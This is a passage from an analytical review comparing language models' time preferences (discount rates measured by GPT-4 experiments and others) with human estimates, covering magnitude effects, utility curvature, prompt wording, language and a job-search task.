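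Frederick and colleagues' review tabulates 42 studies. In 17 of them the highest estimate is above 100% a year, and in five even the lowest is. Most of the extreme figures come from short delays. In a 1996 experiment by Kirby and Marakovic, people chose between real sums of money with delays of six hours to 70 days, and their rates ranged from 500% to 1,500%. Goli and Singh can fairly set such results aside because they compared GPT-4 with studies that used time frames similar to theirs.

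But some studies with longer delays also found rates above one. Holden, Shiferaw and Wik asked people to match real amounts of money and corn a year apart, and found rates of 28% to 147%. Chapman and Elstein's estimates reached 263% for delays of six months to 12 years, and Chapman's reached 300% for delays of one to 12 years. These last two studies asked about health as well as money, which may have raised their top figures. Thaler's questionnaire asked only about money, and the median answer for a one-year wait implied a rate of about 230%. So people sometimes discount as steeply as GPT-4 did, even over a year or more, but these figures are at the top of the human range.

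People's purchases can also imply rates above one. An efficient appliance costs more to buy but less to run, so a buyer who picks a cheaper, less efficient one gives up future savings for money now. Frederick and colleagues report that such choices imply rates of 17% to 20% for air conditioners, 102% for gas water heaters, 138% for freezers and 243% for electric water heaters. These rates are weak evidence about patience, because buyers may not have known how much they would save, or may not have believed the promised savings.

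The US military once gave more than 60,000 employees a choice that was easier to interpret. While downsizing, it offered them a lump sum or yearly payments, such as $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years. The two were generally worth the same at a discount rate of 17.5%. More than 90% of enlisted personnel and over half of the officers took the lump sum. From these choices, Warner and Pleeter estimated rates of 33% to 50% for enlisted personnel and 10% to 19% for officers, according to Huffman and colleagues. These rates are well below one, and they come from choices involving large sums of real money.

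Averages for whole populations are below one too. Huffman and colleagues cite averages of 0.28 to 0.30 from samples meant to represent adults in Denmark, Germany and the United States. Their own sample of Americans aged 70 and over had a mean of 0.54 and a median of 0.58. The true mean is probably higher, because the highest rate their questions could measure was 0.93.

### The average across experiments

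The meta-analysis *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies and converted them all to yearly rates. The mean was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The median was lower, at 0.37, because a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up. Of the 927 estimates, 717 were at or below one and 210 (23%) were above it.

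The highest estimates of human discount rates depend partly on how researchers convert a study's results into yearly rates. The highest estimate in the meta-analysis is 13.7, or 1,370%. Yet the meta-analysis includes a 1995 study by Kirby and Marakovic for which the lowest rate Frederick and colleagues give is 3,678%.

The published average may also be too high. An imprecise experiment will sometimes produce a negative discount rate by chance, and sometimes a very large positive one. Researchers may leave out a negative rate because it looks like a mistake, but a large positive rate is harder to dismiss. If this happens often, the least precise published estimates will tend to be the highest. Matousek and colleagues found that pattern, and four of the methods they used to correct for it gave means between 0.15 and 0.33. They prefer 0.33, which comes from averaging only the estimates with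 high statistical power.

Matousek and colleagues also give two reasons to be careful with the correction. If researchers design their experiments around low rates, they will measure low rates more precisely, and the least precise estimates will be the highest even if researchers report every result. And many experiments never offer a later sum smaller than the sooner one, so they can't produce a negative rate. In either case the correction would remove some genuine high rates. In addition, only 539 of the estimates came with a standard error, so Matousek and colleagues had to approximate the rest.

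The average human δ is below one with or without the correction, but the correction widens the gap between people and GPT-4. A δ of 2 is 2.5 times the uncorrected mean and about six times the corrected one.

### A questionnaire that reverses the comparison

The Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists often use to measure discounting, consists of 27 choices between a sum of money today and a larger sum in 7 to 186 days. One question offers $31 today or $85 in a week. Researchers score the answers by finding the hyperbolic rate k that fits them best.

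In June 2026, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reported results on this questionnaire for Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The human figures came from an earlier study by Kirby and colleagues, which compared people dependent on heroin with a control group. The controls had a k of 0.013 per day. Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B all had 0.0016, and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 0.0025.

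The yearly rate that a given k implies depends on the delay, so the table gives δ for four delays.

| Chooser | k per day | δ over 7 days | δ over 30 days | δ over 186 days | δ over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | 0.013 | 93 | 54 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini, Claude, Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Over a year, the human discount rate is far above one and all four models' rates are below one, which is the opposite of what Goli and Singh found. The one-year column is an extrapolation, because the longest delay in the questionnaire is about half a year. But the reversal also appears over the delays the questionnaire covers, where the human rate is even higher and the rates for Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B are still below one. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose rate is above one at every delay in the questionnaire and falls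 below one only in the extrapolation.

The same study also tested the Qwen models by keeping the sooner sum and the delay fixed in each of the 27 questions and varying the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner one, until the model switched its answer. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, compared with the human value of 0.013. No people took this version, and Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions, so its median covers only those 8. Still, both models were above the human value with this method and below it with the first.

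### Why human estimates vary so much

The controls in the Kirby study discounted far more steeply than Danish adults did, partly because of the length of the delay. When Frederick and colleagues compared studies, they found that rates fell as the average delay grew, but among studies with an average delay of more than a year, the discount factor was almost unrelated to the delay. Goli and Singh cited studies with delays of mostly six months or more, so they drew on the part of the literature where low rates are most common.

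Measured discount rates also depend on whether the sooner payment is immediate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate β, the extra factor that multiplies the value of anything delayed, at 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting. Even this small reduction would give someone with no other discounting, choosing between money now and money later, a yearly rate of about 7% for a one-year wait, 116% for a one-month wait and 2,700% for a one-week wait. The Kirby questionnaire always offers the sooner sum today, while Goli and Singh always placed it a month away.

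The length of the wait still matters when the sooner payment is also in the future. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read, who measured people's discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within it. The rates for the three periods were about equal, so people weren't more impatient about the near future. But when Read compounded those rates, the total was higher than the discounting he measured over the full 24 months. People seem to discount the same stretch of time more when it is split into shorter periods.

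An experiment by Coller and Williams suggests how much the delay, the amount and the range of offers can together affect estimated discount rates. They offered people $500 in one month or a larger sum in three months, and estimated rates of 15% to 25% a year. The Kirby controls' k of 0.013 implies a rate of about 3,200% a year for a wait of 60 days, which is nearly the same wait. But the Kirby questionnaire pays the sooner sum immediately and uses much smaller sums, which people tend to discount more steeply. Coller and Williams also offered at most an extra $90.94 for waiting, or about 173% a year, so their participants could not have shown a rate of 3,200%.

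The offers can influence the answers as well as limit them. Frederick and colleagues note that the first choice in a series tends to shift later answers towards the amount it offered. Someone first asked to choose between $100 now and $103 next year is more likely to then accept $120 next year than someone first offered $140.

The estimates change even more when researchers ask people to name an amount instead of choosing between two. When Frederick and Read asked people what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, a rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median answer was $50, or about 2% a year. When asked what sum in *n* years would equal $100 today, many people seem to simply multiply $100 by *n*. That gives an annual rate of 41% for two years and 26% for ten, so this multiplication alone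 can make discount rates appear to decline with delay.

Whether the money is real seems to make little difference to how much people discount it. Frederick and colleagues knew of only two studies that compared real and hypothetical rewards. People discounted hypothetical rewards *less* in the raw data from both, but in one the difference disappeared after statistical adjustments. Matousek and colleagues found no systematic difference across their much larger collection of studies. This supports Goli and Singh's comparison of language models with people, because a language model's rewards are always hypothetical.

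In the meta-analysis, the participants and the setting made more difference to the rates. Laboratory experiments gave higher rates than field experiments, and studies of students alone gave higher rates than studies with a broader mix of people.

### Stable ranks, unstable rates

The same person can have a rate of 20% in one experiment and 3,000% in another, so these experiments may not measure anything about the person. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* (2019) with 63 students in Shanghai. The students repeatedly chose between four coins immediately and more coins later. In one task, they read delays in seconds and had to sit through the wait. In another, they read delays in days. The third task replaced the text with a tone, whose pitch indicated the number of coins and whose rhythm indicated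 a delay in seconds.

The students who were most impatient in one task tended to be the most impatient in the others. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.76 between the two tasks in seconds and 0.54 between the two written tasks. It was 0.36 even between the tone task and the task in days, which had the least in common.

The average discount rate, k, was about 0.03 per *second* in the written task with short delays and about 0.02 per *day* in the one with long delays. A reward therefore lost half its value after roughly half a minute in the first task and 52 days in the second. The coins were worth more in the task with long delays, but after allowing for that, Lukinova and colleagues still found that the rates differed by a factor of about 10,000.

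People may judge whether a delay is long by comparing it with the other delays in the same task. Students who had just finished the task in days were slightly more willing to wait at the start of the task in seconds, and this wore off within a few trials. This explanation is more likely than that the students read the number and ignored the unit, so that "10 seconds" and "10 days" felt alike. Lukinova and colleagues tested that possibility with another 16 people, who made one set of choices with delays in days and another with delays in weeks. These people treated a week much more like seven days than like one.

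The ranking of people by patience seems to hold only among similar kinds of choice. Frederick and colleagues report weak correlations between people's discount rates for money and for health, and almost none between their rates for gains and for losses. But for choices about money, a person's position relative to other people is more informative than the rate itself. We could find a language model's position by giving it and people the same questions. The questions would have to be the same because a rate of 1.5 might be unusually patient on one set and unusually impatient on another.

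### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same amounts, dates and range of offers, in the same format, and calculating both discount rates with the same formula. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with published estimates, so how fair their comparison is depends on which human study one looks at.

The comparison with Shelley's studies is loose. She asked people to name matching amounts in one study and to rate options in the other, while GPT-4 had to choose between two options. Four of the nine waits in the GPT-4 experiment (one to four months) were also shorter than any in her studies, and people tend to have higher discount rates over short waits.

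The Danish studies match Goli and Singh's much more closely. Harrison and colleagues also asked people to choose between sums of money, over the same span of one to 37 months away. Andersen and colleagues got their 25.2% by assuming that value is proportional to the amount of money, as Goli and Singh did for GPT-4. Andreoni and Sprenger describe this assumption as a recognized source of bias in estimated discount rates. It usually makes them too high, but here it affects both the human and the GPT-4 estimates.

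Goli and Singh also ran their experiment in Danish with amounts in kroner, and GPT-4's discount rate was 1.29, compared with 0.28 and 0.252 for the Danes. The amounts may not match, and nobody gave Danish adults the same 63 questions. But for money due between one month and about three years from now, it is fair to say that GPT-4 discounted four to five times as steeply as people in Denmark did.

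## The size and unit of the payoffs

GPT-4's high discount rates might come from the rewards rather than the wait. Nobody told GPT-4 what a token was worth. The sooner reward was always 1,000 tokens, and the formula treats 2,000 tokens as exactly twice as valuable as 1,000. Goli and Singh tested only whether the unit mattered, by replacing the tokens with money.

### Tokens, dollars and kroner

Goli and Singh took the idea of tokens from Andreoni and Sprenger, who had each student divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date. The students were told that a token was worth 10 to 20 cents on the earlier date and 20 or 25 cents on the later one, and the ratio between the two values set the interest rate. Goli and Singh did not tell GPT-4 what a token was worth. OpenAI also uses "token" for the pieces of text it bills for, and in 2023 a thousand of those cost a few cents with GPT-4.

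An unknown exchange rate doesn't change δ by itself. If value is proportional to the number of tokens, the exchange rate multiplies both options equally and cancels. It matters only if the chooser expects it to change, for example because tokens might expire. Someone with a true rate of 25% who expects tokens to lose half their value each year would need 2,500 tokens in a year to give up 1,000 now, and would appear to have a δ of 1.5.

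Goli and Singh estimated a δ of 1.188 (0.018) with US dollars in English and 1.287 (0.114) with kroner in Danish. They don't label the numbers in brackets, but these are probably standard errors, because their regression tables put standard errors in round brackets and they write confidence intervals in square ones. If so, the 95% intervals run from about 1.15 to 1.22 for dollars and from about 1.06 to 1.51 for kroner, both above one.

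They don't name the prompt for these runs either. The figures are in a footnote to a sentence about the standard prompt, so that prompt is more likely. How much the unit explains depends a good deal on which prompt was used. The token figures in the table are the midpoints of the pooled intervals for languages that mark the future strongly, like English, or weakly, like Danish.

| Run with money | δ with money | δ with tokens, standard prompt | δ with tokens, reasoning prompt |
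|---|---|---|---|
| English, dollars | 1.19 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Danish, kroner | 1.29 | 1.83 | 1.29 |

If the money runs used the standard prompt, changing the unit lowered the rate by about 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Danish. If they used the reasoning prompt, the change lowered the rate by 0.2 in English and not at all in Danish. Both comparisons are rough, because GPT-4's patience varied widely among languages in the same group. Comparing dollars with tokens in English alone would be cleaner, but Goli and Singh plot the estimates for individual languages without listing them.

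The dollar estimate is also oddly precise. Its reported standard error is 0.018, but judging by the pooled intervals, a single language with 630 answers should have a standard error about ten times as large, roughly 0.15 to 0.2. The dollar run may have had far more answers, or GPT-4 may have been much more consistent about dollars than about tokens.

So using tokens may have inflated the headline figures, possibly by a lot, but the gap between GPT-4 and people remains when the payoffs are in dollars. The dollar rate is about four times 0.3, the highest rate that Goli and Singh quote from Shelley's studies. The steep discounting in *LLM economicus?* was also for dollar amounts.

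### The magnitude effect

People discount large sums at lower rates than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* gives the example of someone who takes £15 now over £30 in three months, but would wait three months for £3,000 instead of taking £1,500 now, even though waiting doubles the money in both cases. Researchers have found the effect with real and hypothetical money, among American students and in a representative sample of Danish adults.

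The effect can move a person's rate across the threshold of one. In another of Thaler's questionnaires, which Frederick and colleagues describe in their review, people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. Those answers give δ values of 3, 0.4 and 0.33. (*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* lists the rate for the smallest sum as 39%. This looks like a misprint for 139%, which is what a fourfold increase in a year comes to with continuous compounding.)

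A fixed cost of waiting is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a year but also wants an extra 20 for any wait, whatever the sum. To give up 20 now, they need 20 × 1.05 + 20 = 41 in a year.

| Sum now | Sum needed in a year | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 105% |
| 100 | 125 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,070 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10,520 | 5.2% |

For a one-year wait, the apparent rate is the true rate plus the cost divided by the amount offered. An experimenter who offers only 20 would conclude that this person's discount rate is above one.

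It's hard to see how a fixed cost could explain GPT-4's high rate for payoffs in dollars. If Goli and Singh kept the sooner reward at 1,000, a chooser with a true rate of 5% would need a fixed cost of $1,138 to reach a δ of 1.188 over a year. Benhabib and colleagues' students had a fixed cost of about $4, which would add less than half a percentage point to the rate.

A cost of waiting is a more plausible explanation when the payoffs are in tokens, because 1,000 tokens might be worth very little. But the price of tokens can't be too low for this to work. At a few cents per thousand, even the largest offer in the experiment, 27,000 tokens, would be worth only about a dollar. Someone with a $4 cost of waiting would then never wait, but GPT-4 waited 16% of the time with the standard prompt.

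A fixed cost also fits badly with a constant δ. For a true rate of 5% to look like 183% at every delay, the cost would have to rise from about 86 tokens for a one-month wait to 1,780 for a year and 21,500 for three years. A fixed cost would instead make the apparent rate fall as the wait got longer, much as a fixed bias toward the sooner option would. Changing the size of the rewards would distinguish the cost from the bias.

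Psychologists have other explanations for the effect in people. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) proposes that people subtract from each delayed reward what they could have earned during the wait. That amount matters less when the reward is large. The theory also predicts the opposite effect when people give up nothing by waiting, because their surroundings offer more losses than gains.

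In *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, Gershman and Bhui (2020) propose instead that people discount future rewards partly because they imagine them imprecisely and don't fully trust what they imagine. They also propose that people put more mental effort into imagining large sums. If so, the randomness of people's choices should be tied to the magnitude effect, and Gershman and Bhui found such a link in two older data sets and a new experiment. In the formula used for GPT-4, both the noise parameter μ and δ would then change with the amount.

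The title of *Percent framing* indicates that the magnitude effect is weaker when people see the premium as a percentage. This suggests that people respond to the number of extra pounds or dollars as well as to the rate of return. The offers to GPT-4 gave amounts, not percentages, and the premium for a one-month wait was between 4 and 95 tokens.

### Tests that vary the amount

Goli and Singh's data can't show whether GPT-4 has a magnitude effect, because large rewards appeared only with high interest or long waits. To test for this effect, an experimenter has to multiply both rewards by the same number and keep the dates the same, for example by offering a choice between 20 and 40, then between 1,000 and 2,000.

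The two money runs come close to such a test by accident. If the sooner reward was 1,000 in both, the Danish sum was worth about $150, since a dollar bought roughly seven kroner in 2023. The smaller sum had the higher discount rate, as it would with people, but the difference of 0.10 is within the margin of error, and the language changed along with the amount.

*Sparks of Rationality* is better designed to test for a magnitude effect. Its main questions fall into three bands by the size of the later reward ($25, $55 or $85), with delays of 7 to 180 days. The sooner reward ranged from $11 to $24 in the lowest band and from $35 to $80 in the highest, so the percentage premiums for waiting were similar across the bands. Comparing how often a model waited in each band would therefore show any magnitude effect directly.

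The study doesn't report that comparison. The fitted formula includes the delay and the percentage premium but not the amount, so it pools the three bands. For most of the models, the premium required didn't reliably rise with the delay, and for Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the fitted premium fell. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, with reasoning on or off. A magnitude effect would mean little in a model whose required premium falls as the delay grows, but it would be worth looking for in Qwen3-8B.

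Psychologists already split their results by payoff size. The Kirby questionnaire has small, medium and large sums, and *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011) reports a separate k for each participant at each size, along with the average of the three. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives only one k for each model on the same questionnaire. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, includes delay questions about gains of two sizes, but each model gets at most 13 delay questions, once, which is very little data for a comparison.

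One preprint, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, reports that language models, like people, become more patient as the amounts grow (the magnitude effect). It also reports that the models show the sign effect (people discount gains more steeply than losses) and the hidden-zero effect (people wait more often when each option states when they would get nothing).

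The preprint traces the magnitude effect to the way models represent words. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings of large sums of money were closer to those of words about delay and the future than the embeddings of small sums were. A large number might therefore make the model more likely to choose the later option by association, without weighing the two options. This is plausible, but the similarity doesn't show that the association drives the choices. An experimenter could test this by writing $25 as 2,500 cents. If the association with large numbers matters, the model should become more patient, even though the amount of money is the same.

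The preprint argues on two grounds that the models were not simply repeating what they had read about human psychology. First, the models discounted exponentially, while people discount hyperbolically. Second, the models did not show the decimal effect, which is people's tendency to discount round sums such as $25.00 more steeply than sums such as $25.12. The first point is stronger, because hyperbolic discounting is among the best-known findings in the field. The decimal effect is obscure, so a model that had learned only the famous results would lack it too.

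If GPT-4 shared the magnitude effect, the experiment's large numbers should have made it more patient. The sooner reward was 1,000 and the later one went up to 27,000, but GPT-4 still had discount rates around two. The effect can help explain those rates only if GPT-4 treated 1,000 tokens as a small reward.

Some models barely respond to the amount. In one test, *Temporal Preference Concepts* raised the later sum until the model switched to it. Qwen3-4B switched at some point in 26 of the 27 questions when it answered without a reasoning step, but in only 10 when it had to reason first. With reasoning, it kept $31 today even when the alternative was $620 in a week. It gave possible inflation as one reason for turning down $85, and immediate access to the money as its reason for turning down $620. A fixed cost of waiting would have to exceed $589 to justify turning down the $620.

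### Utility curvature

A second $1,000 is usually worth less than the first. Since the later reward is always larger, a person who cares less about additional money has less reason to wait. If a formula assumes that value is proportional to the amount, its estimate of the discount rate is too high because it includes this effect as well as impatience.

Economists often write the value of an amount x as x^(1 – r), where r is the curvature. At r = 0, value is proportional to the amount. At r = 0.5, four times the money is worth only twice as much. Now suppose that 1,000 today and 1,000 × (1 + δ) in a year are equally good. Setting their discounted values equal gives

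1 + true rate = (1 + δ)^(1 – r)

For GPT-4 with the standard prompt in languages with weak future marking, the midpoint δ is 1.83. This corresponds to a true rate of one when r is about 0.33. With more curvature, the true rate is below one.

Andreoni and colleagues found a similar effect in the students they tested. Allowing for an r of 0.45, a figure taken from choices between gambles, lowered the students' estimated discount rate from 102% to 47%, as the formula above predicts. Someone with that much curvature would trade an even chance of $20 or nothing for a certain $5.67.

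That figure is high for such small sums. A few dollars make almost no difference to a person's overall wealth, so standard theory predicts an r close to zero. Andreoni and colleagues also measured curvature by letting the same students split a payment between two dates. A person with a high r should spread the money out, because the first few dollars on each date are worth the most. But 88% of the choices put everything on one date, and 35 of the 58 students never split a payment. One estimate of r from these choices was 0.053, with a discount rate of 74%.

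The table applies both values of r to the estimates for GPT-4 and for Danish adults.

| Estimate | δ at r = 0 | Rate at r = 0.053 | Rate at r = 0.451 | r at which the rate falls to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tokens, strong marking, standard prompt | 2.08 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, tokens, weak marking, standard prompt | 1.83 | 1.68 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, kroner | 1.29 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
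| GPT-4, dollars | 1.19 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Danish adults, Harrison and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | already below |
| Danish adults, Andersen and colleagues | 0.252 | 0.24 | 0.13 | already below |

Every GPT-4 rate drops below one with the curvature from the gambles, but none does with the curvature from the split payments. The claim that GPT-4's true rate was above one therefore depends on the curvature, which Goli and Singh didn't measure.

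Their data can't supply it, either. With curvature added, the log-odds of choosing the later reward after a wait of t years at interest i become

(t/μ) × [(1 – r) × ln(1 + i) – ln(1 + true rate)]

Halving 1 – r, ln(1 + true rate) and μ together leaves this expression unchanged. For example, a chooser with r = 0, a rate of 183% and μ = 0.5 takes a one-year offer of 100% interest one time in three. So does a chooser with r = 0.5, a rate of 68% and μ = 0.25, and the two are equally likely to wait on every other question. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them, and neither would larger or smaller sums, because with this form of curvature only the ratio of the two rewards matters. For the same reason, this curvature can't produce a magnitude effect.

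Curvature is a weaker explanation for the gap between GPT-4 and people, because the Danish estimates also assume r = 0 and need the same correction. At r = 0.451, GPT-4's rate in kroner is 57% and the Danish rates are 13% and 15%, so GPT-4 still discounts about four times as steeply. Curvature closes the gap only if GPT-4's is much stronger than people's. GPT-4 would need an r of about 0.70 to match the uncorrected Danish rate of 28%, and about 0.84 to match the corrected rates if the Danes have an r of 0.451.

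The limited evidence from other models points the other way. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models that reasoned before choosing between gambles and certain sums valued money almost in proportion to its amount, which means an r near zero. GPT-4 wasn't among them, and the standard prompt gave it no chance to reason first. Models that answered without reasoning often barely responded to a gamble's average payoff, so their choices would be weak evidence about curvature.

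Gambles may be the wrong way to measure the curvature of utility anyway. Andreoni and Sprenger found that people's choices between gambles didn't predict the curvature implied by how they divided money between dates. A more direct test would be to let a model divide its 1,000 tokens between two dates, at a range of interest rates, and see whether it ever splits them.

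## How much the wording of the prompt matters

In a discounting experiment, the payoffs and dates define the choice, and the rest of the prompt is presentation. A model shows prompt sensitivity if its answers change with the wording, language, order or framing of the prompt while the payoffs and dates stay the same.

A prompt that alters the decision itself should change the answers. For example, a higher δ is sensible if the prompt adds that prices will double by next year. δ should stay the same if the prompt only swaps the labels of the two options or translates the question into Danish. Other changes, such as adding "You are a retired teacher", are harder to classify because they leave the payoffs and dates alone but tell the model whose choice to make.

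Even an unjustified effect can be harmless. If a model slightly favors whichever option comes first, an experimenter can ask every question in both orders and cancel most of the effect. An effect is damaging when it shifts the point at which the model switches to the later reward by an amount that nobody could predict from the model's other answers.

### Order, labels and phrasing

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested for both kinds in choices about risk. Their method would work equally well for choices about time. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If A and B are the possible answers, the odds of A are

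e^((score of A – score of B)/temperature)

Economists use the same form to turn the values of two options into choice probabilities. In the formula for GPT-4, the logarithm of each option's discounted value, divided by μ, serves as its score. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can read the scores directly instead of repeating a question many times.

The match comes from the way models pick their next word, so it holds for any scores, including those of a model that simply favors the letter A. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested separately whether the scores behaved like preferences. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary.

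The models always gave the higher probability to an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely chose in circles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). But their choices also depended on how the options were presented. When both options described the same investment, GPT-4o picked its favored label about 99.5% of the time.

Choosing by position does no harm when the options are identical, but models also did it when the options differed. Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models each question in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened when one investment was clearly better. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two investments were about equally good. Discount rates depend on choices of this last kind, because the switching point is where the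 two rewards are equally good.

Rewording the prompt changed the estimates much more for some models than for others. Buchanan and Foster compared the original wording with a compact list and a version that used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The estimated risk aversion of Google's Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, it was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0002 with the list and 0.0058 with the synonyms. That model was the second most risk-averse of the seven with the original wording and the least risk-averse with the list.

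The two models with the least stable estimates were also those whose scores changed least with the returns offered. If the content of a question barely affects the scores, a small effect of the wording can dominate the estimate. A discount rate fitted to a model with a large noise parameter μ would have the same weakness.

### Thinking before choosing

Asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its δ by about a third. Reasoning may have made the rate more accurate by removing noise, or the instruction may have changed the question GPT-4 was answering.

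In the basic formula, less noise makes the choices respond more sharply to the interest rate around the same halfway point, but it can't lower δ.

If the chooser has a fixed lean toward the sooner option, the apparent rate also depends on the noise. The invented chooser with a true rate of 10%, a lean of 2 and a μ of 0.5 had an apparent rate of 199% for a one-year wait. If reasoning halves μ without changing the lean, the apparent rate falls to 81%, although the true rate is still 10%. Less noise could therefore explain the whole drop in GPT-4's δ, but only if much of the original δ came from a lean.

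Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their reasoning before choosing between investments. All four responded more strongly to the returns, though one only slightly, so their choices became less noisy. But estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in two of the models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The preference for the investment listed first grew in three models and reversed in the fourth. The risk estimates correct for the order of the investments, so reasoning must have done more than remove noise.

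Goli and Singh point out that introspection changes people's choices too. There is some reason to prefer a person's considered answer, because it may be the one they would stand by later. A similar argument for GPT-4 would need evidence that further reasoning doesn't change its answer. An experimenter could ask GPT-4 to give the reasons to wait before the reasons to take the money in half of the runs, and reverse the order in the other half. If the order changes δ, the reasoning is itself a source of prompt sensitivity.

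### What a difference between languages could show

GPT-4's patience varied widely between languages. Chen, whose grammatical classification Goli and Singh used, found that speakers of languages with weak future marking save more, smoke less and retire with more wealth. Chen suggested that having to mark the future makes it seem more distant, so people discount it more. But speakers of the two kinds of language also differ in culture and history, so later researchers tried to isolate the effect of grammar.

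*Endogenous language use and patience* (Keller, Kiss and Szakál, 2024) reviews studies that tested whether language affects people's patience, and their results conflict. Two laboratory experiments, one in Chinese and one in German, described the later reward in the present tense to some people and in the future tense to others. The tense made no detectable difference. Two surveys randomly assigned bilingual people to be interviewed in one of their languages. In one survey, people interviewed in Estonian, which marks the future weakly, had more future-oriented attitudes on an environmental question than people interviewed in Russian.

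Keller and colleagues then ran their own test in Hungarian, which allows either the present or the future tense for future events. Nearly 3,500 students chose between 10,000 forints (about €25) immediately and a larger sum in two weeks. The students also built sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years" from a set of words that included the verbs in both tenses. About a quarter of them used the present tense for the weekend, and about 15% used it for an event in ten years.

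Keller and colleagues found no consistent link between the tense students used and their patience. This makes patience a less likely explanation for why people who speak differently about the future also save differently. It doesn't refute Chen's finding, because they compared speakers of one language, who all grew up with the same grammar.

A difference between languages is even harder to interpret in a model. The same model answers in every language, so the closest human comparison is with surveys of bilingual people. But the model also learned from what speakers of each language wrote about money. If German texts recommend saving more often than English ones, a model could be more patient in German, whatever the reason Germans save. A model might also treat the language as a clue about the user. Someone writing from a country with high inflation has a good reason to take the money early,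 so a higher δ in that country's language would then be a response to relevant information.

Varying the tense within one language would be a better test of whether grammar affects δ. English allows both "you get 2,000 tokens in a year" and "you will get 2,000 tokens in a year". If GPT-4's δ were the same for both sentences, future-tense marking would be unlikely to explain the differences among the 22 languages.

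### Patience in a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) measured patience with a job-search task instead of a choice between a sooner and a later reward. They told open-weight models to act as an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and receives one job offer a day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day for life, or refuse it, collect the benefit today and get a new offer tomorrow. The prompt gives the average and spread of the offers and the chance of dying on any given day. The more patient the worker is, the higher the wage they hold out for.

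Cook and colleagues first presented each language model with a range of wages to find the lowest one it would accept. They counted a threshold only if a switching point fitted the answers better than a constant chance of accepting, acceptance was more likely above that point than below it, and less than half the answers on either side contradicted the threshold.

They then calculated the discount factor that would make this threshold the best choice. At the threshold, accepting and refusing are equally good. Refusing costs the difference between the wage and the benefit today. In return, tomorrow's offer may be better, and the improvement would last for life. Their equations reduce to

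rate per day = expected improvement/(threshold wage – benefit)

where the expected improvement is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer exceeds the threshold, counting lower offers as zero. The factor is 1/(1 + rate), and it includes the chance of dying. For an invented worker with a benefit of 140 and offers that average 150 with a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives these values:

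| Lowest wage accepted | Rate per day | Factor per day |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 215% | 0.32 |
| 150 | 80% | 0.56 |
| 160 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 170 | 5.6% | 0.95 |
| 183 | 1% | 0.99 |

Cook and colleagues report average factors for their models that are generally between 0.2 and 0.8. In the invented example, that range covers thresholds from only about 143 to 158, so a small shift in the threshold changes the factor a lot. For nearly every combination of model and prompt, the factors had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. If the factor measured a fixed degree of patience, it would have stayed the same when the wages and benefits changed.

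Factors of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to rates of 25% and 400% per period. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4's yearly δ, because the period in the job search is a day. A rate of 25% a day compounds to a yearly δ with 36 digits. Even the steeply discounting controls in the Kirby study valued a reward tomorrow at about 0.99 of the same reward today.

It is also doubtful that the factors measure impatience. The prompt told the models to maximize lifetime income, so they should have discounted future income only for the chance of dying. If that chance were 1% a day, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would hold out for about 183 in the invented example. A lower threshold could reflect either impatience or a poor solution to a hard problem.

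Some of the models' choices suggest that they solved the problem badly. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which even a completely impatient person, who cares only about today, would refuse. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost everything. For the two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, fewer than half of the thresholds were consistent with any discount factor.

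### The same search as an asset sale

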